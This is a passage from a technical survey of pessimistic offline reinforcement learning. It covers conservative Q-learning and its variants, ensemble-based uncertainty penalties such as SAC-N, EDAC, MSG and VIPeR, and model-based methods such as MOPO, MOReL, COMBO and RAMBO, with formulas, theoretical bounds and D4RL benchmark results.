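The tabular penalty also ignores similarity between actions. In the earlier linear example, PEVI gave the unseen action D only a small penalty because D resembled A. A network does generalize from A to D, but this means that pushing down D's value can also lower A's.

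Che also notes that CQL's update does not use the region of small, high-probability error on which the theoretical guarantees for pessimism depend. Kumar and colleagues do describe a variant that divides the penalty by the number of samples of each action. This penalty shrinks to zero as the data grows, but faster than the sampling error, so α would have to grow with the dataset to keep the lower bound valid.

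CQL has the advantage of needing neither an uncertainty estimate nor a separate model of the behavior policy. Kumar and colleagues argue that earlier methods based on uncertainty performed poorly because offline learning requires much more accurate uncertainty estimates than online exploration does.

### The version that people run

The usual implementation does not push down the current policy's actions directly. It pushes down whichever actions have high Q-values at the moment:

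α × average over the data of ( log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a) ) + ½ × average squared Bellman error,

where the sum is over all actions a′. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum. With two actions valued at 10 and 12, it is about 12.13. This formula comes from letting an adversary choose the distribution of actions to push down, with a bonus for keeping that distribution spread out.

The penalty in this version is α times the negative log-probability of the recorded action under a softmax policy based on Q. This negative log-probability is also the standard loss for imitation learning with discrete actions, so a large α moves CQL toward copying the data.

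When there are only a few discrete actions, a program can compute the sum exactly. For continuous actions, Kumar and colleagues estimate it from 10 actions drawn uniformly at random and 10 drawn from the current policy, weighted to correct for how they were drawn. These weights become noisy for a robot hand with 24 joints. A variant that replaces the uniform distribution with the previous policy trained more steadily on the hand tasks but did much worse in most of the mazes.

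They set α either to a fixed number or automatically. The automatic version raises α whenever the log-sum-exp exceeds the recorded action's value by more than a threshold τ, on average, and lowers it otherwise. In a maze task, it succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 21% for a fixed α of 5. But τ needs care as well:

- With τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and the Q-values fell to around −1 million.
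- With τ = 10, the Q-values on some human demonstration data diverged to above 1 million.
- They settled on 10 for the walking and running robots and 5 for the kitchen and robot-hand tasks.

They made these choices by looking at predicted Q-values, without testing any policy in the simulator. However, the threshold does not depend on dataset size, so the automatic version has no mechanism for shrinking the penalty as the dataset grows, which the theorems allow.

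### Results from 2020

Kumar and colleagues compared CQL on D4RL with behavioral cloning and with BEAR and two versions of BRAC, all three of which keep the learned policy close to the behavior policy. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over four random seeds.

| Dataset | Copying | Best of BEAR and BRAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 107.0 | 108.2 | 104.8 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 111.9 | 4.0 | 111.0 |
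| Hopper, random-expert | 10.1 | 11.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2d, random-expert | 0.7 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| Ant robot, medium maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Ant robot, large maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Pen, imitated demonstrations | 56.9 | 26.5 | 39.2 |

CQL had a large advantage on mixtures of good and bad behavior but little on data from a single policy. In the mazes, the learner must join pieces of different recorded runs, and only CQL reached the goal in the large maze. On a second dataset from the medium maze, BEAR scored 8.0 and CQL 53.7. CQL also beat copying on most of the robot-hand tasks, but the scores there were often close to zero.

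For Atari games, CQL was trained on 1% or 10% of an online learner's experience. With 1% of the data, it scored 14,012 on Q*bert, while the better of two Q-learning methods without this penalty scored 384. With 10%, the difference was much smaller (13,856 against 8,624), and CQL was slightly behind on two of the five games. The experiments used α = 4 with 1% of the data and α = 1 with 10%, consistent with the theory, which recommends a larger α when there is less data.

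They also checked the lower bound by subtracting each learned policy's actual return from its predicted value. A negative difference means that the method underestimated the policy's return.

| Dataset | CQL | CQL that only pushes down | Lowest of 20 networks | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | −43 | −151 | 24,050 | 66 |
| Hopper, mixed | −11 | −23 | 2,470 | 1,399 |
| Hopper, medium | −7 | −157 | 885,000 | 4 |

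The signs fit the theory, although the theorems do not cover these networks. Adding the term that raises the values of recorded actions made the estimates less pessimistic and the policies better. On Hopper's medium data, the average return was 1,866 with the term and 1,028 without it.

### When the penalty is too strong

Since CQL penalizes rare actions, it should have trouble when good behavior is a small part of the data. Suppose experts always take an action that random behavior almost never includes. The expert policy's divergence is then about 1 if experts supply half of the data, and about 9 if they supply a tenth. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert and random data for Walker2d and HalfCheetah in different proportions, and CQL's performance fell as the random share rose.

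In *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022) lower the values of unseen actions only as far as necessary. In their idealized algorithm, MCQ, an unseen action gets a value just below that of the best action in the data for that state, so it is never the top choice. Its value can still be high, so the network doesn't need to learn a sudden drop at the edge of the data. For finite tables, they prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as the behavior policy. In 2024 they corrected an error in the definition of the update. They say this hardly affects the theory and does not affect the practical algorithm.

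The practical algorithm can't list the actions that the behavior policy might take, so it trains a generative model to imitate them. It draws 10 actions from the model and uses the highest of their Q-values as the target for actions from the learned policy. Lyu and colleagues describe this as free of erroneous overestimation, but their bound still allows the target to be too high by 18% of the largest possible return if the model's action probabilities are off by up to 1% in total and γ is 0.99.

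They ran the official CQL code on a newer version of the D4RL datasets. The table averages their scores over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

| Data | CQL | MCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium | 57.8 | 77.9 |
| Medium-replay | 72.0 | 83.2 |
| Medium-expert | 96.4 | 104.3 |
| Expert | 100.4 | 104.9 |

MCQ gained the most on the weaker datasets, as we would expect if CQL's penalty kept the policy too close to poor behavior. But Lyu and colleagues tuned their penalty's weight for each task, so the comparison probably overstates MCQ's advantage.

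Values that are too low can also do harm later, when the policy starts to learn online. Suppose a good policy is worth 10 but CQL values it at 2. If the learner then tries a poor action and finds it is worth 5, that action looks like an improvement. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect on a robot task, where a CQL policy got worse at the start of online training and recovered only as its Q-values rose to a realistic level.

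The fix changes one line of code. In the part of the penalty that pushes values down, it replaces Q(s, a) with the larger of Q(s, a) and the behavior policy's value in that state, estimated from the recorded returns. Once a Q-value falls below the behavior policy's value, the penalty stops pushing it down. In the example, if the behavior policy were worth 6, the good policy's estimate would stay at about 6 or above, and the action worth 5 would no longer look attractive.

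Nakamoto and colleagues compared the methods on 11 tasks, mostly mazes and robot manipulation. CQL's average score rose from 42 before online training to 71 after it, and Cal-QL's rose from 44 to 90. On a pen-turning task, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. The similar averages before online training suggest that the scale of the values matters little offline, where the policy depends only on how the actions compare. The fix made almost no difference on a diverse maze dataset, where CQL's values were already realistic, but it helped a lot on a narrow one.

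*Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces CPQL, which combines CQL's penalty with targets that use the rewards from several recorded steps before bootstrapping. The paper describes CQL as highly sensitive to α, and reports that CPQL works across a wide range of settings and consistently beats methods with one-step targets on D4RL. It also proves that CPQL's policy is at least as good as the behavior policy, and that the bound on its loss is smaller than CQL's.

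### A guarantee against the best covered policy

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) gave the first analysis of how much data CQL needs beyond the tabular case, almost six years after the algorithm appeared. It assumes that the function class contains the optimal policy's Q-function, but not necessarily those of other policies. This suits CQL better than the assumption behind PSPI and ATAC, which applies to every candidate policy.

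Even with Bellman completeness and single-policy coverage, this assumption is not enough for any algorithm. In one example, the learner knows that the optimal Q-function is one of only four candidates, but the data it needs can still grow with the square root of the number of states, because narrowing down the value function does not always show which action is safe.

CQL does have a guarantee if the objective also includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy. Let κ be the weight of that penalty, λ the weight of the Bellman error relative to CQL's own penalty, H the number of steps, C the optimal policy's coverage coefficient and n the number of transitions. Up to logarithms, the loss is at most of order

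(H⁴/κ²) × ( λH²/n + HC/λ ).

The proof also requires the recorded states at each step to follow from those at the step before, as they do in whole runs. The gaps between the values of the preferred and recorded actions then add up to roughly the estimated value of the initial state minus the behavior policy's return. Penalizing the gaps therefore lowers this estimated value, which Bellman-consistent pessimism minimizes directly.

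The bound is smallest when λ grows as √n, which makes the loss shrink as 1/√n. The weight of CQL's penalty then falls as 1/√n, the same rate at which Kumar and colleagues' condition on α relaxes. The constants are large. With 10 steps and κ = 0.1, the factor H⁴/κ² is a million. Liu and colleagues also measure the loss with the reference-policy penalty included, and they estimate each Q-function's targets with a separate regression instead of taking them from the previous round. The usual CQL code does neither, and it normally keeps α or τ fixed however much data there is.

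## Estimating uncertainty with neural network ensembles

PEVI subtracts more from an action's estimated value when the data contain less information about that action. CQL does not estimate uncertainty, so it can penalize rare actions whose values are already well known. Several deep methods try to recover PEVI's penalty by training a group of critics, called an ensemble, and measuring how much their value estimates differ.

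Deep algorithms need a substitute for PEVI's formula because it requires a fixed set of features, while a neural network learns its own. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2023) point out in *VIPeR* that earlier neural versions of the formula had to invert a matrix whose size grows with the number of parameters. For a network with 100,000 parameters, a matrix with one row and one column per parameter has 10 billion entries and takes up about 40 gigabytes.

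Using only the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as the features φ takes less computation. This method passes every recorded state and action through the network, sums φφᵀ to get Λ, and subtracts β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) as before. With 256 outputs, Λ is easy to invert. But the proof then requires the environment to be a linear MDP in the features the network learned, and Λ goes out of date as those features change. The network may also give an unfamiliar action almost the same features as a familiar one. In the earlier two-feature example, an unseen action with the features (1, 0) would get action A's small penalty of 0.10β, however different its real effects were.

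### Disagreement as a penalty: PBRL

*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang et al., 2022) uses the standard deviation of K critics' estimates at each state and action, written U(s, a), as the penalty. ("Bootstrapping" here refers to a statistical technique for estimating uncertainty, not to training a critic on its own estimates.) The critics start from different random weights, and their estimates should end up close together where there is plenty of data and further apart elsewhere.

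Each training step of their algorithm, PBRL, has three parts:

1. For recorded actions, move critic k toward r + γ( Qₖ(s′, a′) − β₁U(s′, a′) ), where a′ is the current policy's action.
2. Sample actions from the current policy in recorded states, and move critic k toward Qₖ(s, a) − β₂U(s, a), or toward zero if that is negative.
3. Update the policy to choose actions for which the lowest of the K critics is high.

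The second part is needed because the first doesn't train the critics on unfamiliar actions. The second part's target is the critic's own estimate minus a penalty, so it keeps pushing the value down as long as the critics disagree. Bai and colleagues start with a large β₂ and reduce it during training. They also tried several alternatives, including a penalty on large weights, and found that only the sampled actions controlled the values of unfamiliar actions.

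On Walker2d, the uncertainty estimate U was smallest for recorded actions, slightly larger when the researchers added a little noise to them, and much larger for random actions. PBRL averaged 74.4 over 15 walking and running datasets, compared with 67.4 for CQL and 67.6 for TD3+BC. Six critics were enough for reasonable results.

So U ranks actions sensibly, but an uncertainty quantifier must also be at least as large as the error. The best values of β₁ were between 0.0001 and 0.01. If the critics' estimates followed a normal distribution centered on the truth, subtracting 0.01 standard deviations from one of them would still leave it too high almost half the time. Most of PBRL's pessimism therefore presumably comes from the sampled actions.

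*Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) also found that ensembles alone did not estimate uncertainty well enough. The estimates are least reliable early in training, when the networks are still close to their random starting weights. The paper's algorithm, SCORE, therefore keeps the policy close to the recorded actions at first and gradually removes this constraint.

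### The minimum of many critics: SAC-N

Ordinary SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their values to limit overestimation. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon et al., 2021) simply increases the number of critics to N. The resulting algorithm, SAC-N, uses the lowest of the N values in both the policy's objective and the Bellman target, which all the critics share.

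Taking a minimum amounts to subtracting a penalty. Suppose the critics' estimates for some action are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The lowest of them is then, on average, about

m − Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8)/(N − π/4 + 1) ) σ,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function and π is the number 3.14….

| Critics | Average distance of the minimum below the mean |
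|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6σ |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 50 | 2.2σ |
| 100 | 2.5σ |
| 500 | 3.0σ |

Going from 10 critics to 500 lowers the estimate by 1.5 for a recorded action on which the critics differ by σ = 1, and by 30 for an unfamiliar action with σ = 20. An and colleagues observed this pattern on HalfCheetah, where random actions received a larger penalty than recorded ones and the difference grew with the number of critics.

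Changing the number of critics is an inefficient way to control the penalty, since 50 times as many networks only double it. SAC-N used 10 critics on HalfCheetah, 20 on most Walker2d datasets and 200 to 500 on Hopper. The large number needed on Hopper helps explain why the lowest estimate from 20 networks overestimated returns so badly there in the CQL experiments. On datasets from an agent's training history, which contain more varied behavior, five critics or fewer were enough for all three robots.

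### Critics that agree in the wrong places: EDAC

An and colleagues traced the need for hundreds of critics to the way their values change around recorded actions. Suppose all the critics assign the same value to a recorded action a, and consider a nearby action a + kw, where w is a direction and k a small distance. To a first approximation, the variance of their values there is

k² wᵀ Var(∇Q) w,

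where ∇Q is a critic's gradient with respect to the action. If all the gradients point almost the same way, this variance is small in at least one direction. The policy can then move away from the data in that direction with hardly any penalty. On Hopper, SAC-N performed worst when the gradients were most closely aligned.

Their second algorithm, EDAC, adds a term that penalizes the cosine similarity between each pair of critics' gradients at recorded actions. With 10 critics on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 50 on Hopper, EDAC reached slightly higher average scores than SAC-N. But diverse gradients cannot entirely make up for having few critics. If an action consists of 24 numbers, one for each joint of a robot hand, the gradients of 20 critics can differ in at most 19 independent directions. In at least five other independent directions, the critics' estimates change by the same amount to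 first order.

Pushing the critics' values apart directly did not work. On Walker2d's expert data, the strongest version gave the critics' values a standard deviation of 10.6 for recorded actions and 15.1 for random ones, so it penalized good actions heavily as well as bad ones. EDAC's standard deviations were 1.2 and 10.5. Its policy had a return of 5,236, compared with 368 for the direct method.

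The table shows some of An and colleagues' scores, with the number of critics in brackets.

| Dataset | SAC | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 (10) | 65.9 (10) |
| Hopper, random | 9.9 | 5.3 | 31.3 (500) | 25.3 (50) |
| Hopper, medium | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 (500) | 101.6 (50) |
| Walker2d, expert | 0.7 | 109.3 | 107.4 (100) | 115.1 (10) |
| Pen, human | 4.3 | 35.2 | 9.5 (100) | 52.1 (20) |
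| Average of 18 walking and running datasets | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |

SAC-N may have scored poorly on the human pen data because the dataset has only 5,000 transitions. Neither method scored above 1 on the hammering or relocation tasks. An and colleagues tuned the number of critics and the weight of the diversity term for each dataset or robot, so the scores benefit somewhat from testing in the simulator.

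Large ensembles took less computing time than one might expect from their size, because a graphics processor can run the networks in parallel. On Hopper, 1,000 training steps took 21 seconds for ordinary SAC, 31 for EDAC, 38 for CQL and 44 for SAC with 500 critics. SAC with 500 critics used 5.1 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1.8 for EDAC and 1.4 for CQL.

### Shared and independent targets: MSG

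In SAC-N, every critic learns from the same pessimistic target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that sharing a target in this way can make the final estimate optimistic.

Suppose an action is a single number, the critic is linear in the action, and the data contain the actions 1 and 2. The critic's prediction for action 3 is twice its value at 2, minus its value at 1. If pessimism lowers the target at 1 by one unit and leaves the target at 2 alone, the prediction at 3 rises by one unit. Bootstrapping can then spread the increase to other states.

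Ghasemipour and colleagues derive the penalty for a fixed policy and infinitely wide networks. Let e be the list of random differences that a critic's starting weights cause in one round of training, and let B be the matrix that carries these differences through later rounds of bootstrapping. The total penalties are

- √( average of (Be)² ) with independent targets, where each critic bootstraps only from its own values;
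- B √( average of e² ) with shared targets.

The first penalty is the square root of an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, but the second can be because B may contain negative numbers, as in the straight-line example. In 221 of 1,000 simulated datasets with linear critics, shared targets gave at least one state-action pair a negative penalty. Each dataset had 25 transitions and 60 input features, so this result is weak evidence of how often negative penalties occur on benchmarks.

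Ghasemipour and colleagues' algorithm, MSG, trains each critic on its own targets and trains the policy to maximize the critics' mean minus 4 or 8 standard deviations. By An and colleagues' formula, an ensemble would need about 19,000 critics for its minimum to lie 4 standard deviations below its mean. MSG can also add CQL's penalty, which Ghasemipour and colleagues found necessary on narrow datasets, such as pure expert data, and on Hopper and Walker2d.

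The largest gains were in the ant robot's mazes. The CQL and IQL scores come from earlier papers.

| Maze and dataset | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 74.0 | 87.5 | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

The result of 72.6 in the large maze came without any CQL penalty, so the ensemble provided all the pessimism there. The versions with shared targets differ by only two lines of code, but they failed completely in the medium and large mazes with both 4 and 64 critics.

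The evidence is less clear for walking and running tasks. A shared minimum over four critics did as well as MSG, but increasing the number to 64 made it much worse on 7 of the 12 datasets. An and colleagues, however, needed hundreds of critics with a shared minimum to do well on Hopper. The two teams used different implementations, and neither paper resolves the conflict between their results.

Sharing a pessimistic target can be sound, as it is in PEVI. In a linear MDP, lowering the next state's value cannot raise an expected target, and PEVI's penalty covers the remaining regression error. Neither property is guaranteed for a neural network.

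### Agreement is not accuracy

Independent targets ensure that MSG's estimate is no higher than the average of its critics. But an uncertainty quantifier has to bound the estimation error, and critics trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

Different starting weights make critics disagree about actions that are missing from the data, but not necessarily about actions with too few samples. In the bandit with 101 arms, suppose each critic is a table that starts from random values and trains until it fits the data exactly. If a poor arm's only sample had a reward of 1, every critic gives that arm a value of 1. Their disagreement is zero, so an ensemble of any size would choose a poor arm, just as the greedy rule does. This problem matters less for D4RL's walking and running robots, whose simulated physics is deterministic, than it would for medical records.

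Nguyen-Tang and Arora address this by adding random noise to the data. Their algorithm, VIPeR, makes the same backward pass as PEVI but replaces the computed penalty. At each step, it does the following:

1. Make M copies of the regression data for this step, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every target.
2. Train one network on each copy, with a randomly shifted penalty on its weights.
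3. Use the lowest of the M predictions as the pessimistic Q-function.

With linear functions and the same regularization as in PEVI, the standard deviation of the predictions is exactly σ√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), which is PEVI's penalty with σ in place of β. In the bandit, this standard deviation is 0.71σ for an arm with one sample and 0.01σ for an arm with 10,000. Noise therefore makes the critics' predictions differ wherever data are scarce, even for recorded actions.

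The ensemble's minimum prediction must be low enough at every state-action pair simultaneously. In the linear case, each network has a 16% chance of predicting at least one standard deviation below the noise-free estimate at any given pair. Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow for as many as 10⁸² pairs, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. About 1,100 networks are still enough to achieve this for a single step with 95% probability, because the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

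### What the proofs cover

Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that VIPeR's loss with K recorded runs of H steps is at most of order κH^(5/2)d̃/√K, up to logarithms. Here κ measures how far the data differ from the optimal policy's behavior, and d̃ is an effective number of features. They describe VIPeR as the first provably efficient offline algorithm for general environments with neural networks. VIPeR's time to choose an action does not grow with K, whereas methods that compute confidence widths need time of at least order K².

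The proof requires networks with a single hidden layer that is much wider than the number of samples. The features of such a network hardly change during training, so it behaves almost like a linear function and the argument for linear functions still applies. The critics in SAC-N and EDAC have three layers and learn their features as they train. VIPeR also trains separate networks for each step, using a separate share of the runs, while the D4RL methods train one set of critics for all steps, on small random batches and with targets that keep changing.

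In Bai and colleagues' proof for linear MDPs, the sampled unfamiliar actions play the same role as the identity matrix in Λ. The proof requires these actions to cover every feature direction and to have the correct Bellman targets. Nobody can compute those targets without trying the actions, so PBRL uses the critics' own estimates minus a penalty. The theorem also requires a penalty weight that grows with the length of the task and the square root of the number of features, but the experiments worked best with a weight of 0.01 or less.

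### Cheaper estimates

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N as often needing a large ensemble for stable performance. One way to reduce the computation is to let the critics share most of a network. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that training 64 separate critics ran at 11% of the speed of training one, while training a shared network with 64 outputs ran at 88%. But the shared version was unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings, as did two other designs that work well in supervised learning.

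Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use only the two critics that most algorithms already train. They take half the gap between the two values as the standard deviation and subtract it from the mean with a weight of 1 throughout, which gives exactly the lower of the two values, as in ordinary SAC. They change how the algorithm picks actions during training by moving each action a short distance in the direction that raises this lower bound fastest. They report that this improves TD3+BC and another existing method on D4RL.

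Two critics give a very noisy estimate of uncertainty. If their values were independent draws from a normal distribution, half the gap between them would be less than a tenth of the true standard deviation about one time in nine. The policy is trained to choose actions with high lower bounds, so it will tend to find those where both critics have little data but happen to give similarly high values.

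## Pessimism through a learned model of the environment

Most of the methods so far estimate values directly from the dataset. Model-based methods instead fit a model of the transitions (and of the rewards, if these are unknown) to the dataset, then train a policy on runs simulated in the model. The recorded next states are fixed targets, so fitting the model is ordinary supervised learning without bootstrapping. The model also learns from every transition, even when rewards are rare, and remains useful if the goal changes.

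### How a policy exploits its model

A learned model is reliable only near its training data. Suppose it is right almost everywhere but wrongly predicts that a movement missing from the data would throw a robot far forward. Policy training searches for high predicted returns, so it will tend to find that movement, a problem researchers call model exploitation.

In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies in a learned model with no safeguard. The policies did about as well as those of earlier offline algorithms, but on three of four simulated robots their actual returns could fall quickly after a few hundred updates.

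Even without pessimism, training with a learned model can work better than training a critic on the recorded data alone. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) tested MBPO, an online method that simulates short runs from recorded states and trains SAC on a mixture of real and simulated steps. On HalfCheetah's replay data, MBPO scored 47.3 and SAC alone scored −2.4.

### The worst model that fits the data

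Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, apply the version-space idea to models. Their algorithm, CPPO, finds the model P̂ in a class M that makes the recorded transitions most likely. The version space contains every model P in M for which

average over the data of TV(P̂, P)² ≤ ξ.

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same set of next states. CPPO scores each policy by its lowest return across these models and selects the policy with the highest score. A second version, which is usually easier to compute, keeps the models whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum.

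The main assumption is realizability: M must contain the true model. With rewards between 0 and 1, the loss against any comparator policy c is then, with high probability, at most

constant × 1/(1 − γ)² × √( C log(|M|/δ) / n ).

The coefficient C is the models' squared errors over the comparator policy's visits, divided by their squared errors over the data. It never exceeds the corresponding ratio of visit frequencies.

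The proof begins like the one for Bellman-consistent pessimism. The true model is in the version space with high probability, so the loss is at most the comparator's true return minus its score. That difference is at most γ/(1 − γ)² times the worst model's average TV error over the state-action pairs the comparator visits. With γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.001 can change the return by about 10, out of a maximum of 100. Models in the version space have small errors on the data, and C limits how much larger their errors can be on the pairs the comparator visits.

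Bellman completeness is unnecessary because the recorded next states don't depend on the policy or on any value estimate. But Uehara and Sun acknowledge that researchers usually consider model realizability a stronger assumption than value-function realizability, since the model class has to describe the dynamics completely. In return, the bound doesn't depend on the number of policies, so the comparator can base its actions on the whole history of a run.

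CPPO's general bound is loose for small problems. In a tabular problem with S states and A actions, it requires about SA/(1 − γ) times as much data as the best rate for VI-LCB, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 states, 10 actions and γ = 0.99, that is 100,000 times as much.

CPPO is also impractical to run, because it requires finding the worst model for every policy. Uehara and Sun propose a Bayesian alternative that repeatedly samples a plausible model and improves the policy in it, without explicit pessimism. Its guarantee holds on average over the prior, not for each environment. Deep methods such as NEUBAY also take a Bayesian approach.

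### MOPO: a penalty on the reward

MOPO trains the policy in a single estimated model but changes the reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

The theory requires u to be at least as large as the model's error at every state and action. The factor λ converts an error about the next state into a loss of return. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and u bounds the total variation error, λ is γ/(1 − γ), or 99 when γ is 0.99. When u is 0.01, the penalty λu is then 0.99, almost the largest possible reward for a step.

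With a valid u, a policy's return in the penalized model never exceeds its true return. The learned policy π̂ therefore satisfies

J(π̂) ≥ J(c) − 2λ × the expected discounted sum of u along c's path in the learned model,

for any comparator c. PEVI's guarantee has the same form.

The code trains several networks that each predict a mean and a standard deviation for the next state and reward, and it uses the largest predicted standard deviation in place of a valid u. Yu and colleagues say that this estimate lacks theoretical guarantees, and they treat λ as a setting to tune.

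A predicted standard deviation also differs from model error. A model trained on a million recorded flips of a fair coin predicts a large standard deviation, even though the model is almost exact. And for an action missing from the data, every network can predict a small standard deviation and still be wrong.

The penalty helped on most D4RL datasets but not all. On Hopper's medium-expert data, it lowered MBPO's score from 56.0 to 23.7.

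### MOReL: ending the run in a bad state

MOReL classifies state-action pairs as known or unknown. A pair is known if the model's total variation error there is guaranteed to be at most α. Any unknown pair leads to an added state called HALT, which gives the reward −κ forever.

If rewards lie between −R and R, κ equals R, and the starting states are known, a policy's return in this pessimistic model can exceed its true return by at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)². The return in the model is therefore only an approximate lower bound on the true return. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the excess could be almost 20R, where the maximum possible return is 100R.

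The loss against the optimal policy is at most twice this excess, plus a planning error and

2R/(1 − γ) × expected value of γ^T,

where T is the time at which the optimal policy first reaches an unknown pair. With γ = 0.99, this term is about 73R if T is 100 but only 1.3R if T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can avoid such a loss in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor.

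In practice, the code trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predicted next states. If that distance exceeds a tuned threshold, the state-action pair counts as unknown. This test replaces the guaranteed error bound, but it fails if all four networks make the same mistake. Still, in experiments on four robots, returns in the pessimistic model tracked the real returns and never substantially exceeded them.

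Under MOPO, a policy can also take one uncertain step, incur the penalty and continue back to states that the data cover well. MOReL rules this out because it ends the rollout at the first step that crosses its uncertainty threshold.

Both methods can penalize uncertainty that does not affect value. Suppose a model's predictions are unclear about whether a robot will land slightly to the left or right, but both positions have a value of 10. Guo, Shao and Geng (2022), in *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief*, argue that such a step needs no special treatment. A worst-model method would leave the step's value at 10, while a reward penalty would lower it.

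### COMBO: a value penalty on simulated data

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, question whether MOPO's uncertainty estimate works. On two tasks that required new behavior, it predicted the model's actual error poorly. COMBO replaces it with CQL's value penalty, applied to simulated states and actions. Its critic minimizes

β × ( average simulated Q − average recorded Q ) + ½ × average squared Bellman error,

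with the Bellman error measured on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps. Let ρ be a pair's share of the policy's simulated visits, d its share of the recorded data, and f the proportion of recorded steps in the mixture. In a table, each update changes the Bellman target by

−β (ρ − d) / ( f d + (1 − f) ρ ),

if the current policy generates the simulated steps. For a pair missing from the data, this is −β/(1 − f), or −2β when f is 0.5. In a table, CQL's penalty on a missing action would have no limit.

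For a large enough β, COMBO's estimate of the policy's average value over the initial states is at most the true value. Yu and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions on β and the penalty, the policy is at least nearly as good as the behavior policy. As f increases, the guarantee depends more on sampling error and less on the model's bias.

These results do not require an uncertainty estimate for each pair, but the necessary β still depends on the unknown sampling error and model bias. The code chooses β from a few candidates by comparing the size of the penalty term, without testing policies in the simulator. It also replaces the policy's full distribution of simulated visits with the recorded states and short runs from them.

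Learned models helped most on tasks with a new goal. In the first two tasks below, robots that had learned to run had to jump or run at an angle. In the third, a robot arm had to close a door using data from opening it. In each case, researchers relabeled the old data with rewards for the new goal. The COMBO paper reports these average returns and success rates.

| New task | Best recorded run | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO | CQL |
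|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, jump | 1,809 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 5,309 | 741 |
| Ant, run at an angle | 2,312 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,777 | 2,473 |
| Robot arm, close door | success | 65.8% | 42.9% | 98.3% | 36.7% |

### RAMBO: training the model to be pessimistic

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, turn Uehara and Sun's problem into an algorithm that can run on D4RL. It alternates between improving the policy and changing the model to minimize

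λ × the policy's return in the model − average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions.

Training the model to lower the return raises the probability of next states and rewards that are worse than the critic predicts. The likelihood term counteracts this on recorded transitions but does not directly restrict the model elsewhere.

The proof's lower bound is the policy's return under the worst model in the version space. The code takes gradient steps with a fixed λ, which isn't guaranteed to find the worst model or to keep the model within the version space. For each dataset, Rigter and colleagues chose among three combinations of λ and simulation length by testing policies in the simulator. One of the three set λ = 0, which turns off adversarial training, and it worked best on some datasets.

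Adversarial training helped overall. On 12 walking and running datasets, RAMBO averaged 68.9 with the adversarial updates and 57.9 without them. With settings chosen offline using a rule based on the Q-values, it averaged 65.5.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Methods that plan for the worst model belong to the older study of robust Markov decision processes. These replace the usual single transition model with a set of possible models, called an uncertainty set, and the aim is to find the policy that maximizes the lowest return over that set.

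Earlier work usually takes the uncertainty set as given, while CPPO constructs it from data. A common simplification lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Values can then be calculated backward, as in PEVI, but the estimates can all be low at once, as they can with PEVI's separate penalties.

Guo and colleagues identify two further reasons why robust methods can be too cautious. First, two policies may do equally well in the worst model but very differently in the others, so comparing their worst cases does not show which is better. Second, researchers usually fix the uncertainty set before choosing the policy, so the set may contain models that are unnecessarily bad for a particular policy.

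Guo and colleagues' alternative starts from a probability distribution over possible dynamics. At each simulated step, it draws N candidates and uses the one with the k-th lowest expected value. With N = 10 and k = 2, this gives the most weight to dynamics around the 11th percentile. Raising N makes the method more pessimistic, and raising k makes it less so. They report clear improvements over earlier methods on 9 of 18 D4RL datasets without tuning for each task.

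### ARMOR and the meaning of "worst case"

Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply relative pessimism to models. Their algorithm, ARMOR, takes a reference policy, such as a rule already in use, and chooses

π̂ = the policy with the highest minimum over P of J_P(π) − J_P(reference),

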